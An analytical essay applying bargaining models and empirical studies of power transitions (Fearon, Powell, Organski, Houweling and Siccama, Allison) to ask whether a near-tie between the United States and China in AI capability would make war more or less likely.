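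Monteiro replied that the period had been far from peaceful. The United States fought interstate wars over Kuwait and Kosovo and in Afghanistan and Iraq, and it was at war for 13 of the 22 years after 1989, or 59 per cent. On the figures Monteiro uses, it had been at war for about 15 per cent of the years between 1776 and 1989.

He also explained why this might happen. A dominant state can try to preserve existing arrangements, change them in its own favour or withdraw from managing them. Weaker states that oppose it have no rival great power to protect them, so if it stays involved they may seek nuclear weapons, which gives the dominant state a reason to attack before they get them. If it withdraws, other states may fight each other over disputes it would once have settled.

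Monteiro's rebuttal of Wohlforth is weaker than the war figures suggest. He accepts that great powers cannot fight each other while only one exists, and he does not claim that such a world is more violent overall than one with two or more. He also says that two decades are too short to test his theory properly. The wars he counts were terrible for Iraqis and Afghans, but none was between great powers, so they do not refute Wohlforth's argument about the kind of war people fear between the United States and China.

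Amodei used the same vocabulary for AI in a January 2025 essay on export controls. He wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, the world would be "unipolar" at least temporarily, and only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models. He was unsure whether this would last but thought AI's ability to help build better AI might turn a temporary lead into a durable one.

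How far the post-1991 experience applies to such a world depends on the size of the lead. Monteiro counts China among the major powers that could deter even the dominant United States, because of its nuclear weapons. If an American lead in AI left that deterrent intact, his theory would predict that the United States is more likely to go to war with weaker states than with China. The theory would no longer apply if a decisive strategic advantage let the dominant power control the external behaviour of every other state, because Monteiro says the system would then be a hierarchy. Other countries would then need to worry less about war and more about what the dominant power would demand of them.

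### What a near-tie would prevent

A near-tie would leave neither country with a decisive strategic advantage. If American and Chinese systems were about equally capable, and each country had enough computing power to use them, each could probably counter what the other built. Neither government could dictate terms to the other, and neither would have to fear elimination. The case for a near-tie also concerns liberty, because if the leaders of a country with no serious rival became tyrannical, they could do great harm and nobody outside could stop them.

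He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, make the related argument that nuclear deterrence and military technologies that favour defence make a major war between the United States and China unlikely, though they don't rule out large-scale fighting, possibly over Taiwan. They acknowledge that a foolproof offensive capability held by only one great power or coalition could change this, but consider that unlikely in the near term because advanced technologies spread so fast.

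Their argument depends on that speed of diffusion. It would be much weaker if laboratories kept their best systems secret and improved them within months.

Equality deters war only when each side could still retaliate after a surprise attack, which is why nuclear powers put missiles on submarines. If the United States and China could each cripple the other by attacking first, equal AI capabilities would not make them safe. If AI made surprise attacks more effective, a near-tie could give each country a reason to attack before the other does.

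The two countries may also balance each other without a near-tie in AI, because different kinds of power can offset each other. As Monteiro notes, the British navy checked Napoleon's army, and Soviet conventional superiority in Eurasia balanced American power in 1945–49, even though only the United States had the atomic bomb for most of that period. China's factories and nuclear forces could similarly allow it to resist American demands even if it trailed in AI.

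### More than two AI powers

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, discusses a broader version of the balance-of-power argument in *My techno-optimism* (2023). Some people hope to avoid a single dominant AI by having many people and companies build AIs of similar strength. Buterin finds the idea interesting, but his experience trying to keep Ethereum decentralised makes him worry that such an equilibrium is inherently unstable. The philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly warned in *Superintelligence* (2014) that even if several powers develop superintelligence at about the same time, a later breakthrough could allow one of them to take control.

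A tie between the United States and China might well involve more than two actors. Each country has several leading AI companies, and He and colleagues expect AI to give companies, non-governmental organisations and wealthy individuals more influence. They think the spread of technology can help to keep great-power change peaceful. Waltz's reasoning about the number of actors suggests that it could make that change less peaceful, because governments would have more actors to watch and more chances to misjudge them. The theft of a company's model could also shift the balance between the two governments without either planning it.

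### How long a tie would have to last

The Cold War is an imperfect guide to a near-tie because the superpowers had decades to get used to each other. In a shorter version of his argument, Mearsheimer (2019) describes the peace as "precarious at first, but increasingly robust". His 1990 article puts Europe's major Cold War crises between 1945 and 1963, with no East-West crisis there afterwards, so the rivalry took 18 years to settle down. The United States also had a large nuclear lead for much of that period, so a defender of parity could blame the early crises on that imbalance. Either way, the calmest years came after both sides had learned a great deal about each other's forces and behaviour.

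A near-tie during takeoff might last only months. It might stop either country from immediately dominating the other, but leaders would not rely on it if they expected it to end soon. They would need to believe they could respond in time to a rival's next advance. Copying and espionage could help them catch up, but perhaps not fast enough if AI systems were rapidly improving their successors.

If leaders stopped expecting the near-tie to last, balance-of-power reasoning could become a case for war. Morgenthau regarded preventive war as a natural outgrowth of balance-of-power politics. A Chinese government that had felt safe with a three-month lag might no longer feel safe if it expected the lag to reach a year, even while the two countries' AI systems were still close to equal.

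## Why the speed of a power shift may matter more than the balance

Organski and Waltz disagreed about which balance of power is safest, so neither helps much in telling a near-tie that will last from one that is about to end. Bargaining theorists ask instead why two sides ever fight, since both lose something by fighting and could agree beforehand to roughly the settlement that a war would produce.

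### The deal both sides would prefer

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives an example in which two states have $100 to divide. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each state, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

Changing the odds shifts the range of acceptable splits but does not eliminate it. If one state had an 80 per cent chance of winning, fighting would be worth $60 to it and nothing to its rival, and both would prefer a split that gave the stronger state between $60 and $100. In general, if a state wins with probability p and war costs the two sides a and b, as shares of the prize, both prefer any division that gives the state between p − a and p + b to war. That range is a + b wide, whatever p is. In this simplest case, parity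 is therefore no more dangerous than preponderance, and war between sensible leaders needs some further cause.

One possible cause of war is a prize that nobody can divide. Trump's claim that whoever wins AI wins makes AI sound like such a prize. Fearon thinks these prizes are rare, because states can add money or concessions on other issues to a deal. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that even an indivisible prize leaves room for a deal. The two states could draw lots, with each state's odds equal to its chance of winning the war, and avoid the destruction of fighting. But the loser of the draw might fight anyway, and no court or police force could stop it.

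That leaves two explanations. States may misjudge each other's strength or resolve because each has reasons to bluff. Or they may both see a deal they prefer to war but know that one of them will break it later. This is called the commitment problem.

Better information makes bluffing harder but doesn't necessarily stop states from breaking promises. In Powell's example, British leaders in the 1930s were unsure how much Hitler wanted and made a series of concessions to find out. As they learned more, they became more convinced that they would rather fight him than give him what he wanted. If the United States and China inspected each other's AI laboratories, they might similarly learn that one of them was about to pull ahead for good.

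### Power and benefits

Powell (1996) had earlier examined the dispute between the two older schools directly in *Stability and the Distribution of Power*, which models two states bargaining over territory. They take turns proposing a division, and the state that receives a proposal can accept it, reject it or attack. Neither knows exactly how willing the other is to fight.

Organski expected preponderance to keep the peace because a weak state is more likely to accept any particular demand. Balance-of-power theorists worry that a strong state also demands more. Both effects occur in Powell's bargaining game. Powell found that the risk of war in the game depends on the gap between the share of benefits each state already has and the share it could expect to win by force, rather than on parity or preponderance as such. When the gap is small, neither state could gain enough by fighting to outweigh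 its losses, and the probability of war is zero. As the gap widens, the probability generally rises.

The table shows the idea with invented numbers. Fighting costs each state 10 per cent of the prize.

| A's present share | A's chance of winning | Who would gain by fighting |
|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 50 per cent | Neither |
| 80 per cent | 80 per cent | Neither |
| 50 per cent | 80 per cent | A, by 20 per cent of the prize |
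| 80 per cent | 50 per cent | B, by 20 per cent of the prize |

Power is equal in the top and bottom rows, but only the top row is safe. This makes Organski's idea of dissatisfaction more precise. A state is dissatisfied if it expects to gain more from war, after subtracting its losses from fighting, than it has now. By this reasoning, a near-tie in AI that made China as powerful as the United States would be dangerous if the United States still received most of the benefits of the international order and refused to give any up.

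Powell's 1996 model assumes that the distribution of power stays fixed while the states bargain, an important limit that he acknowledges. In the bottom row, A could avoid war by giving B some of its share. But if B will be even stronger next year, A also has to consider what B will demand then.

### The state that is losing ground

In Organski's theory the attacker is a rising challenger, but in Levy's 1987 article on preventive war it is the declining state. Dale Copeland argued in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars usually begin when a dominant military power expects a deep decline that it cannot reverse. If there are several great powers, such a state has to be much stronger than any one rival to attack, since it may have to fight more than one. If there are only two, it may attack even when they are roughly equal.

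Copeland's argument fits a contest between the United States and China uncomfortably well, but which of them is declining depends on which expects to be weaker. That would be the United States if the forecast is that China will catch up, or China if the forecast is that an American takeoff will leave it behind, even though China's economy has been rising for decades.

How the declining state is governed may also matter. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) argues that authoritarian leaders of declining states have preferred preventive war, whereas no democracy had ever started one against a rising challenger. That would make a declining China more worrying than a declining United States. But there are few cases to judge from, and Levy later argued that preventive motives were important in democratic Israel's attack on Egypt in 1956.

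### Fearon's condition

Fearon worked out when a declining state would be better off attacking, even if both states know everything about each other and neither enjoys war. In each period, such as a month or a year, the two states divide a prize worth 1. They care less about the future than the present, so a prize in the next period counts d times as much as one now. If d is 0.9, an endless series of prizes is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

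In each period the riser demands a share of the prize, and the decliner accepts or fights. The riser would win a war with probability p1 in the present period and a higher probability p2 in every later one. The winner of a war keeps the whole prize from then on, and fighting reduces the decliner's payoff by a one-time amount c.

If the decliner fights now, it can expect

(1 − p1)/(1 − d) − c.

If it waits, the riser will use its new strength. From the next period on, it will demand as much as it can without provoking a war, leaving the decliner only what a war would then be worth, (1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c. The riser can try to make up for this in advance by letting the decliner have the whole of the present prize, but that is worth only 1. Waiting is therefore worth at most

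1 + d × [(1 − p2)/(1 − d) − c].

The decliner attacks if fighting is worth more than waiting. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − d and cancelling gives Fearon's condition for war:

d × p2 − p1 > c × (1 − d)².

Suppose d is 0.9 and the two states are evenly matched, so that p1 is 0.5. If the riser's chance of winning will rise to 0.55, the left-hand side is 0.495 − 0.5, which is negative, so the decliner has no reason to attack however small c is. If the chance will rise to 0.7, the left-hand side is 0.63 − 0.5, or 0.13. Dividing this by (1 − d)², which is 0.01, suggests that the decliner will attack if c is below 13.

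That figure is too high because it allows the riser to push the decliner's payoff below zero. At p2 = 0.7, a war in the next period would be worth 3 − c to the decliner, which is negative when c is above 3. But the worst the riser can normally do is take the whole prize, so in that case waiting is worth 1, the decliner's prize for the present period. Fighting now is worth 5 − c, so the decliner attacks only if c is below 4.

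| Riser's later chance of winning | d × p2 − p1 | Decliner attacks if c is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.005 | No positive cost |
| 0.58 | 0.022 | 2.2 |
| 0.60 | 0.040 | 4 |
| 0.70 | 0.130 | 4 |
| 1.00 | 0.400 | 4 |

Increasing the shift beyond 0.6 has no further effect, because the decliner has nothing left to lose. If c is more than 4, the decliner stays at peace even when the riser is certain to win any later war, because its losses from a war now would be too great.

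That changes if the decliner expects to be destroyed or subjugated. Suppose that p2 is 1 and that in the next period the riser will inflict a loss L besides taking the prize. Waiting is now worth 1 − 0.9L, and the decliner attacks if c is below 4 + 0.9L. If L is 10, as much as all the future prizes together, the threshold rises from 4 to 13.

This assumes that c already includes whatever the decliner would suffer by losing a war now. If defeat today would bring the same subjugation, the decliner must weigh an even chance of suffering L now against the near-certainty of suffering it later. The threshold is then 4 + 0.4L, or 8 when L is 10. Fear for survival still strengthens the case for attacking, but less than half as much.

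In the basic version, without L, Fearon says the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not an attack. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Nobody expected Iraq to invade the United States, but an Iraq that controlled much of the Gulf's oil could have demanded a great deal. A Chinese government might similarly fear what an American government with far better AI could demand over trade or Taiwan, even if it never expected an American attack.

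The starting balance matters too, though not in the way either older school would predict. For a large shift, the threshold without L is (d − p1)/(1 − d). If the decliner is still far stronger and the riser's present chance of winning is only 0.1, the threshold is 8, twice as high as at parity. If the riser's chance is already 0.9, the threshold is zero, because the decliner is too unlikely to win for an attack to be worthwhile. Parity therefore falls in the middle. The case for attack is strongest when a much stronger state is about to lose its lead, and it disappears once the shift is nearly over.

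### Large and fast

Powell's 2006 article generalises this result. By avoiding war, the two states save whatever the fighting would have destroyed, and the rising state can use those savings to offer the declining one concessions so that it doesn't attack. Bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is worth more than the savings. The rising state would then have to promise concessions far into the future, and once it was strong it would stop making them.

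Spreading a shift over several periods can remove the danger of war. The rise from 0.5 to 0.7 in a single period led to war if c was below 4. If the same rise comes in four steps of 0.05, the left-hand side of Fearon's condition is negative at every step, so the decliner has no reason to attack, however low the cost of war. In the first period the riser can leave the decliner 95 per cent of the prize, which is enough to make up for the fall in the decliner's chance of winning from 50 to 45 per cent. The riser can then make nearly as good an offer in the next period.

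With d at 0.9, the rising state's chance of winning has to grow by more than about 11 per cent of its current value in one period before any preventive war makes sense. Starting from 0.5, that is about 5.6 percentage points. Most historical power shifts were probably much slower. If, as a crude approximation, a state's chance of winning equals its share of the two rivals' combined power, a challenger that goes from 80 to 120 per cent of the leader's power raises its chance from about 44 to 55 per cent. With a growth advantage of 2 percentage points a year, this takes 20 years, so its chance of winning rises by about half a point a year. With an advantage of 20 points, it takes two years, and the chance rises by about 5 points a year, which is close to the threshold if a period is a year.

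The result also depends on who can make take-it-or-leave-it offers. In Fearon's version the riser makes them, so it keeps everything the two sides save by not fighting. Powell gives this advantage to the decliner and assumes that war permanently destroys a share s of the prize. If both states are very patient and the shift comes in one step, war follows when

shift × (1 − s) > s.

If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the riser's chance of winning has to jump by more than 25 points for war to be worth starting. From an even start, that chance can't rise by more than 50 points, so a war that destroyed more than a third of the prize would never be worth starting. This is much more reassuring than Fearon's version. Real negotiations fall somewhere between the two versions, which is a good reason not to treat any of these thresholds as an estimate.

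Powell also shows that an advantage to striking first works like a sudden shift in power, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. Suppose each side wins 60 per cent of the time if it attacks and 40 per cent if it is attacked. If the two sides' costs of war add up to less than 20 per cent of the prize, any division of the prize leaves at least one side better off attacking. Fearon doubts that this has often been enough to cause a war. He thinks such advantages more often narrow the range of possible deals, which makes other problems harder to solve.

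### What AI could change

AI could affect every term in Fearon's condition, and in some cases it could push in either direction.

| Term | What AI could do | Effect on the decliner's reasons to attack |
|---|---|---|
| The riser's later chance of winning | Raise it suddenly, for example through a breakthrough in cyberattack | Stronger, up to a point |
| The time the shift takes | Compress decades into a year or two | Stronger, if leaders see the shift coming |
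| The cost of war | Make sabotage of data centres look cheap, while leaving nuclear retaliation as costly as ever | Stronger for sabotage, weak for open war |
| The value of the prize | Make technological leadership worth much more | Stronger, because the same war costs less in comparison |
| The loss from subjugation | Give the leader the means to overthrow rival governments, or enough wealth to share | Stronger or weaker, depending on what the leader is expected to do |

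The losses from a war probably matter most, and people disagree about them because they disagree about nuclear weapons. In the worked example, the whole future is worth 10, and a war is worth starting only if the losses are below 4. A nuclear war would fail that test unless the declining state thought waiting meant its own destruction, but a covert attack on a few data centres might pass.

Leaders who care more about the future have more reason to start a preventive war. If d were only 0.5 and the two sides were evenly matched, no shift in power could justify one. A president thinking mainly about the next election might therefore be less likely to start a preventive war than one thinking about the next century.

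*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two explanations for war, commitment problems and bluffing, to the months before one state develops superintelligence. It gives more weight to commitment problems and concludes that the risk of war is significant. It calls the danger pre-emptive war, though the usual term would be preventive war.

### When a near-tie is safe

If both countries expect a near-tie in AI to last, the rising country's chance of winning a war stays the same in every period, and Fearon's condition is never met. This supports the balance-of-power theorists, but only for a tie that leaders expect to persist, perhaps because each side quickly copies the other. A stable American lead would not meet the condition either, provided that China's share of the benefits roughly matched its power.

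A race that either side might win is also less dangerous than it sounds. Suppose that one country will make a breakthrough that raises its chance of winning a war from 0.5 to 0.7, and that each is equally likely to be that country. Each side's expected chance of winning after the breakthrough is still 0.5, so neither gains by attacking now. Leaders have a motive for preventive war when they think they know who will win the race. They could have one earlier if they dread subjugation much more than they value victory, which seems likely for most governments.

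A near-tie may be most dangerous when it is visibly about to end. The two countries' armed forces would still be close to equal, so the country about to fall behind would have a reasonable chance of winning a war, and the expected shift in power would be large. Once the leader had pulled away, the other country would have less reason to attack because it would be less likely to win.

Even a stable tie may lead to war if it is expensive to maintain. Powell describes a separate route to war that requires no shift in power. States must keep spending money to deter each other, and one may decide that a single war to remove the threat would be cheaper. If two very patient states together spent 15 per cent of their resources on deterrence for ever, at least one of them would prefer a war that permanently destroyed 10 per cent. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster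 Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. He did not start that war, and the United States paid for deterrence for decades. But an AI race that took a growing share of both economies could revive this argument for war.

### Whether leaders would see the shift coming

In Fearon's model, the declining state knows exactly how much weaker it will be in the next period. No government knows this about AI. Suppose a declining state thinks its rival's chance of winning a war may jump from 0.5 to 0.7, or may stay at 0.5. If the cost of war is 1, attacking makes sense only if the state believes the jump is more than 33 per cent likely. If the cost is 3, the threshold is 44 per cent. A government that attacks on a wrong forecast has fought a war to prevent a shift that wasn't going to happen.

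Doubt has a similar effect on the fear of subjugation. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that America's adversaries may not be sure that AI can provide a decisive strategic advantage, that the United States is about to get one, or that it would use one to threaten their survival. If a Chinese leader gave each of these an even chance, and they were independent, the chance of all three would be one in eight, and a loss of 80 would count as a loss of 10. Adversaries may also expect any American advantage to be temporary, which would reduce the loss further.

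Uncertainty can also make war more likely. A leader may overestimate a rival's progress as easily as underestimate it, and losing national independence might be so terrible that a one-in-eight chance of it is enough reason to attack. Leaders may not notice a very fast takeoff until it is over, so the more worrying speed is one that gives them time to see the shift coming and attack, but not to negotiate.

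The historical evidence also suggests caution. In 1914 Russia's growing military power alarmed German leaders, and Fearon accepts that this made them more willing to risk war. But they seem to have hoped at the start of the crisis that Russia would back down, so he doesn't think the preventive motive produced the war by itself, and he cites Levy for the view that it rarely does. *War Is in the Error Term* objects more broadly that Fearon's explanations give necessary but not sufficient conditions for war. On that account, explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Fearon's condition can be used to identify a dangerous situation, but not to estimate the probability of war.

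### Whether the shift is open to negotiation

Governments influence the rise from p1 to p2, which Fearon's condition takes as given. They decide how many data centres to approve, which chips to sell and how much military research to fund. If a rising state knows that growing too fast will provoke an attack, it has a reason to grow more slowly. Fearon recognised this in 1995, noting that under the old European practice of "compensation", a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which reduced their reasons for preventive war.

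Fearon took the idea further in a 1996 paper, which Powell describes. Two states bargain over territory that is itself a source of military strength, so every concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Fearon found that the state giving ground never fights as long as a small concession produces only a small change in power. The stronger state takes a little at a time, each time as much as its rival will give up without fighting. War becomes possible when a small concession produces a jump in power, for instance because the next piece of land contains a mountain pass. Powell adds that if war destroys a fixed share of the prize and the state giving ground makes the offers, the jump has to be fairly large for war to be possible.

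Thomas Chadefaux's *Bargaining over Power* (2011) showed that if states know each other's strength and can negotiate freely over the sources of power, shifts in power never lead to war. They can agree to limit the shift, as states have done by demilitarising zones and abandoning weapons programmes. If a war does happen, something must have made those negotiations impossible or not worth holding.

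For AI, the question then becomes whether the two governments can control the sources of power in small, visible steps, rather than how fast power will shift. Computing power looks fairly suitable, because the United States could sell China more chips or fewer, and either country could delay a data centre by a few months. A finished AI model or a new training method is more like the mountain pass, because a country that obtains it gets the full benefit at once and can't convincingly give it back. A deal would also fail if AI capability turned into military power only at some threshold that neither side could identify in advance.

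Each government would have to be able to check that the other was keeping its side of the deal, and breaking it would have to take long enough for the other to respond. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might eventually enable countries to make binding commitments, which would remove the cause of the problem. But AI would have to become able to make such commitments trustworthy before it became able to make one country dominant, and nobody knows which will come first.

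## What the historical record shows

Nobody can check Fearon's condition directly against history, because no archive holds a past government's odds of winning a war at the time or ten years later. Researchers have instead listed pairs of states, estimated each state's strength from its population, industry and armed forces, and counted how often war followed different balances of power. They have few wars to count. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, gives an average of one great-power war per decade over the past five centuries and notes that the frequency has declined. That comes to about fifty wars, and most researchers use only those since 1816, when the standard figures on national strength begin.

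### Organski and Kugler's twenty cases

In *The War Ledger*, the founding test of power-transition theory, Organski and Kugler divided the years from 1860 to 1975 into periods of roughly twenty years and looked at pairs of the strongest powers in each, which gave them 20 cases. In 10 of them, the two powers were roughly equal and one overtook the other, and five of those pairs went to war. None of the other 10 pairs went to war. Four were unequal, and six were equal without either power overtaking the other.

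The difference between five wars in 10 cases and none in the other 10 is just about statistically significant by the usual 5 per cent standard. If overtaking made no difference and the 20 cases were independent, all five wars would fall in one group of 10 or the other about 3 per cent of the time (two-sided Fisher exact test, p = 0.03).

But the cases aren't independent. Organski and Kugler drew their wars from a list of four: the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. At least one war must therefore appear more than once among the five warring pairs. If we remove one duplicate, leaving four wars in 10 cases against none, p rises to 0.09. If we instead move one war from the overtaking group to the other, p rises to 0.30. The absence of war in 10 cases is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, since ten pairs with a 20 per cent risk of war each would all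 stay at peace about one time in nine.

### Overtaking compared with equality

In *Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (1988), Houweling and Siccama raised serious objections to Organski and Kugler's procedure and repeated the test with different data and a different method. They still found a link between overtaking and war, among all the major powers as well as the strongest few. Organski and Kugler had found it only among the strongest.

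*Escalation to world war* (Houweling and Siccama, 1992) splits 1816 to 1975 into eight periods of about twenty years. It sorts the pairs of major powers in each period into three groups: unequal, equal (within 20 per cent of each other), and those in which one power overtook the other. The table gives its counts of how many pairs in each group fought.

| Balance during the period | All major powers | Three or four strongest |
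|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 17 of 75 (23%) | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Equal, neither overtook | 4 of 18 (22%) | 1 of 7 (14%) |
| One overtook the other | 12 of 26 (46%) | 8 of 17 (47%) |

Equally powerful pairs of states fought no more often than unequal pairs. Pairs in which one state overtook the other fought about twice as often as the rest, or nearly three times as often among the strongest powers. For an AI near-tie, this is more useful than a single finding about parity because it distinguishes a lasting tie from a temporary one. It also fits Fearon and Powell's arguments better than the older power-transition and balance-of-power theories, since Fearon and Powell expect conflict to come from shifts in power rather than from its level.

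I would treat these numbers with caution. A Fisher test comparing overtaking with all other cases gives a p-value of about 0.03 for all major powers and 0.07 for the strongest, but it assumes that the pairs are independent. They are no more independent here than in *The War Ledger*. In the First World War, two major powers fought six others, so that war alone could supply as many as 12 warring pairs.

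The timing is also imprecise. If a war and an overtaking fall in the same twenty-year period, the war may have come first and caused the overtaking, since defeated countries lose people, territory and factories. Houweling and Siccama call their own design rather primitive because nobody has a theory of how long states take to respond to a shift in power.

Under their rule for new major powers, a state that joins the list with a higher score than an existing member counts as having overtaken it. China joined in 1950, the year it went to war with American and other United Nations forces in Korea. That war is therefore counted as a case of overtaking, even though China had just ended a civil war rather than grown past another power.

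### Parity in larger samples

To get more cases, researchers turned from great powers to all pairs of states. Bremer's *Dangerous Dyads* (1992) examined every pair of states, or "dyad", from 1816 to 1965. When he considered each factor separately, he found that wars started more often between states of about equal power. He then considered several factors together and ranked the conditions that make a pair war-prone. A shared border came first, followed by the lack of an alliance, the lack of an advanced economy and the lack of democracy. The lack of an overwhelming power advantage on either side came fifth of six.

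This is modest support for preponderance. In this literature, "overwhelming" often means a ratio of around ten to one, so a two-to-one advantage would not qualify. The United States is far from a ten-to-one advantage over China in overall national power, although Parrack estimates its advantage in AI computing power at nine to one. The two countries also do not share a border, which Bremer found to be the most dangerous condition.

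Other researchers also studied the great powers but measured their strength differently. Woosang Kim added the support each power could expect from its allies. In studies published in 1991 and 1992, which together reached back to 1648, he found that war was more likely when the two sides were about equal with allies counted. He found much less evidence that overtaking mattered. William Moul's 2003 study of great powers from 1816 to 1989 also linked parity to war. Both results count against reading the table above as proof that equality is harmless. They also suggest that an American lead over China could look quite different once Japan, South Korea and the European allies are included.

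The most damaging objection is that parity may have no effect on conflict. States enter the international system in clusters, as when an empire breaks up, and new neighbours tend to have similar strength and unsettled borders. Gibler's *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017) argues that relative strength then barely changes, so equal neighbours stay equal while they quarrel over matters that date from their founding. When he accounted for the conditions in which states entered the system, the link between parity and militarised disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. A militarised dispute is a clash in which a state threatens, displays or uses force, and most never become wars. Gibler found no relationship between parity and wars either.

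Gibler's argument applies best to new, neighbouring states and worst to great powers that have grown at very different rates. It doesn't explain Germany's overtaking of Britain. But it weakens the use of large samples to confirm Organski's theory, since most pairs of states in those samples have little in common with the United States and China.

According to *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), scholars still disagree on whether parity or preponderance is more likely to trigger militarised disputes. The article attributes part of the confusion to distance. A country is weaker the farther from home it fights, so two states that look equal on paper may be very unequal where they would fight.

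### Whether satisfaction makes a difference

Organski's theory requires a dissatisfied challenger, so a test of parity or overtaking alone covers only half of it. Because satisfaction is hard to observe, researchers have had to use proxies for it.

Douglas Lemke and Suzanne Werner (1996) treated an unusually fast military build-up, one that outpaces the dominant state's, as a sign that a challenger is committed to changing the existing order. Among both the great powers and the states of South America, they found that war was most likely when parity and this commitment occurred together, as power-transition theory predicts. But a government that expects a war will also arm for it, so a build-up may show that war is coming without showing that discontent with the international order is the reason.

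Indra de Soysa, John Oneal and Yong-Hee Park (1997) tested power-transition theory with two measures of power, gross domestic product and the standard capability index, and found that support for it depended on the measure. Lemke and William Reed replied in the same journal with "Power Is Not Satisfaction", and the original team answered there with "But Power and Wealth Are Satisfying". Because the dominant state is nearly always both strong and content, it is hard to say which of the two keeps it from starting wars.

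Sobek and Wells (2013), in *Dangerous Liaisons*, studied all pairs of states from 1816 to 2001 and found that a power transition raised the risk of a militarised dispute, regardless of whether the two states were powerful or their preferences differed. This suggests that a transition may be dangerous even when the rising state is satisfied. If so, making China more content with the international order would reduce the danger less than power-transition theorists hope. However, the result concerns disputes, most of which involve no deaths, and a measure of similar preferences across all countries is a crude guide to whether a particular rising power resents a particular order.

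In studies that test overtaking separately from parity, overtaking has the better record as a predictor of war. Parity is associated with war in some samples but not in others. There is less evidence on the role of states' satisfaction with the international order, although much of Organski's theory depends on it.

### Expected shifts

None of these tests measures what leaders expected, although bargaining theorists think that expectations drive preventive war. In *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015), Sam Bell and Jesse Johnson used a statistical model to forecast each state's future power, and treated the forecasts as a stand-in for leaders' expectations. They found that when a state's expected chance of winning a future war rose, the other state in the pair became more likely to start a war against it.

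Of all the tests, this one comes closest to Fearon's argument, and its result supports him. It shows not only when war is more likely but also that the state expected to lose power is the one that attacks. But the forecasts were made decades later from production figures, so they don't show what a cabinet believed at the time. The method also works only when earlier figures can predict changes in power, so it suits industrialisation better than a sudden technical breakthrough.

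In his work on the power cycle, Doran argued that states are most likely to fight at "critical points", when their relative rise or decline changes course and leaders have to revise their expectations. In the version that Houweling and Siccama report for the top-ranking powers, all 11 cases of involvement in war followed a critical point. Nine other cases with a critical point stayed peaceful, as did all 16 cases without one. If this pattern is real, unexpected changes in leaders' forecasts are dangerous, and an AI takeoff would change forecasts more abruptly than anything in Doran's data. But researchers can identify a critical point confidently only in hindsight, which leaders at the time did not have.

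### What the capability index counts

Most of the studies since the 1980s rely on one measure of power, the Composite Index of National Capability. The Correlates of War project, a long-running effort to collect data on wars, compiles it from six figures:

- total population
- urban population
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption
- military personnel
- military spending

The project calculates a country's share of the world total for each of the six figures, and the index is the unweighted average of those shares. A country with 20 per cent of the world's people, 20 per cent of its steel and so on would score 0.20.

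The index favours size over quality. A tonne of cheap steel counts as much as a tonne of specialised alloy, and a conscript counts as much as a fighter pilot. It leaves out nuclear weapons, technology and wealth per person. Some of its data are also missing, including military spending for about 14 per cent of country-years between 1816 and 2001.

Few people believe what the index implies about China and the United States. By 2007 it gave China about 20 per cent of the world's capability and the United States about 14 per cent. Taken literally, these figures mean that the power transition Organski forecast finished years ago, without a war, and that China is now comfortably preponderant. The index also put the Soviet Union ahead of the United States for much of the 1970s and 1980s, when the Soviet economy was far smaller.

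Some scholars prefer gross domestic product, and others subtract from it what a country needs to keep its people alive. This "surplus domestic product" would have kept analysts from overrating nineteenth-century Russia. *The Balance of Power and War* notes that researchers use these alternatives much less widely than the index. The choice of measure probably makes little difference across all the world's countries, because most pairs, such as the United States and Luxembourg, are so unequal that every measure ranks them in the same order. It matters a lot for two countries near parity, because a small difference between measures can change which country was ahead and the year one passed the other.

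A more basic test of any measure is whether the side it rates as stronger tends to win. In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the capability ratio, one state's share of the pair's combined index score, was barely better than random guessing at predicting the outcomes of militarised disputes. They then used machine learning to build the Dispute Outcome Expectations score from the same underlying data, and it did about ten times as well.

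Averaging the raw figures therefore discards most of the useful information in them. This is a serious problem for the debate over parity, because the quantity that matters in Fearon's and Powell's models is the probability of winning. If the capability ratio is a poor guide to that probability, a study that finds no effect of parity may simply have measured parity badly, and a study that finds an effect may have picked up something else. Disputes can also end in a draw, or with the stronger state backing down because it cares less about the issue, so no measure of strength will ever predict outcomes very well.

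Carroll and Kenkel used the better score to repeat an earlier study of power and benefits, and the result changed. According to PoliSciData's *Predicting War Just Got Better by Thinking About Who Has Power*, they found conflict most likely when the state with fewer benefits is preponderant. This mismatch is also the dangerous one in Powell's bargaining model. The finding counts against the simple claim that a clear lead keeps the peace, because the danger depends on whether the leader already has a share of the benefits that matches its strength. On most accounts the United States does, so its preponderance is less worrying on this evidence than China's would be.

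### Allison's sixteen cases

The best-known figures on power transitions come from a much less formal exercise in *Destined for War* (2017), by the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison. He listed 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted 12 that ended in war. The other four were Spain's rise past Portugal in the late fifteenth century, the American rise past Britain, the Cold War, and Germany's rise in Europe since 1990. Allison called the danger of war in such cases Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on Athens' growing power and the fear it caused in Sparta.

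Twelve of 16 is 75 per cent. The cases are not a random sample, and critics such as Steve Chan, in *Thucydides's Trap?* (2020), have attacked both the selection and the coding. Even if the cases were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 48 to 93 per cent.

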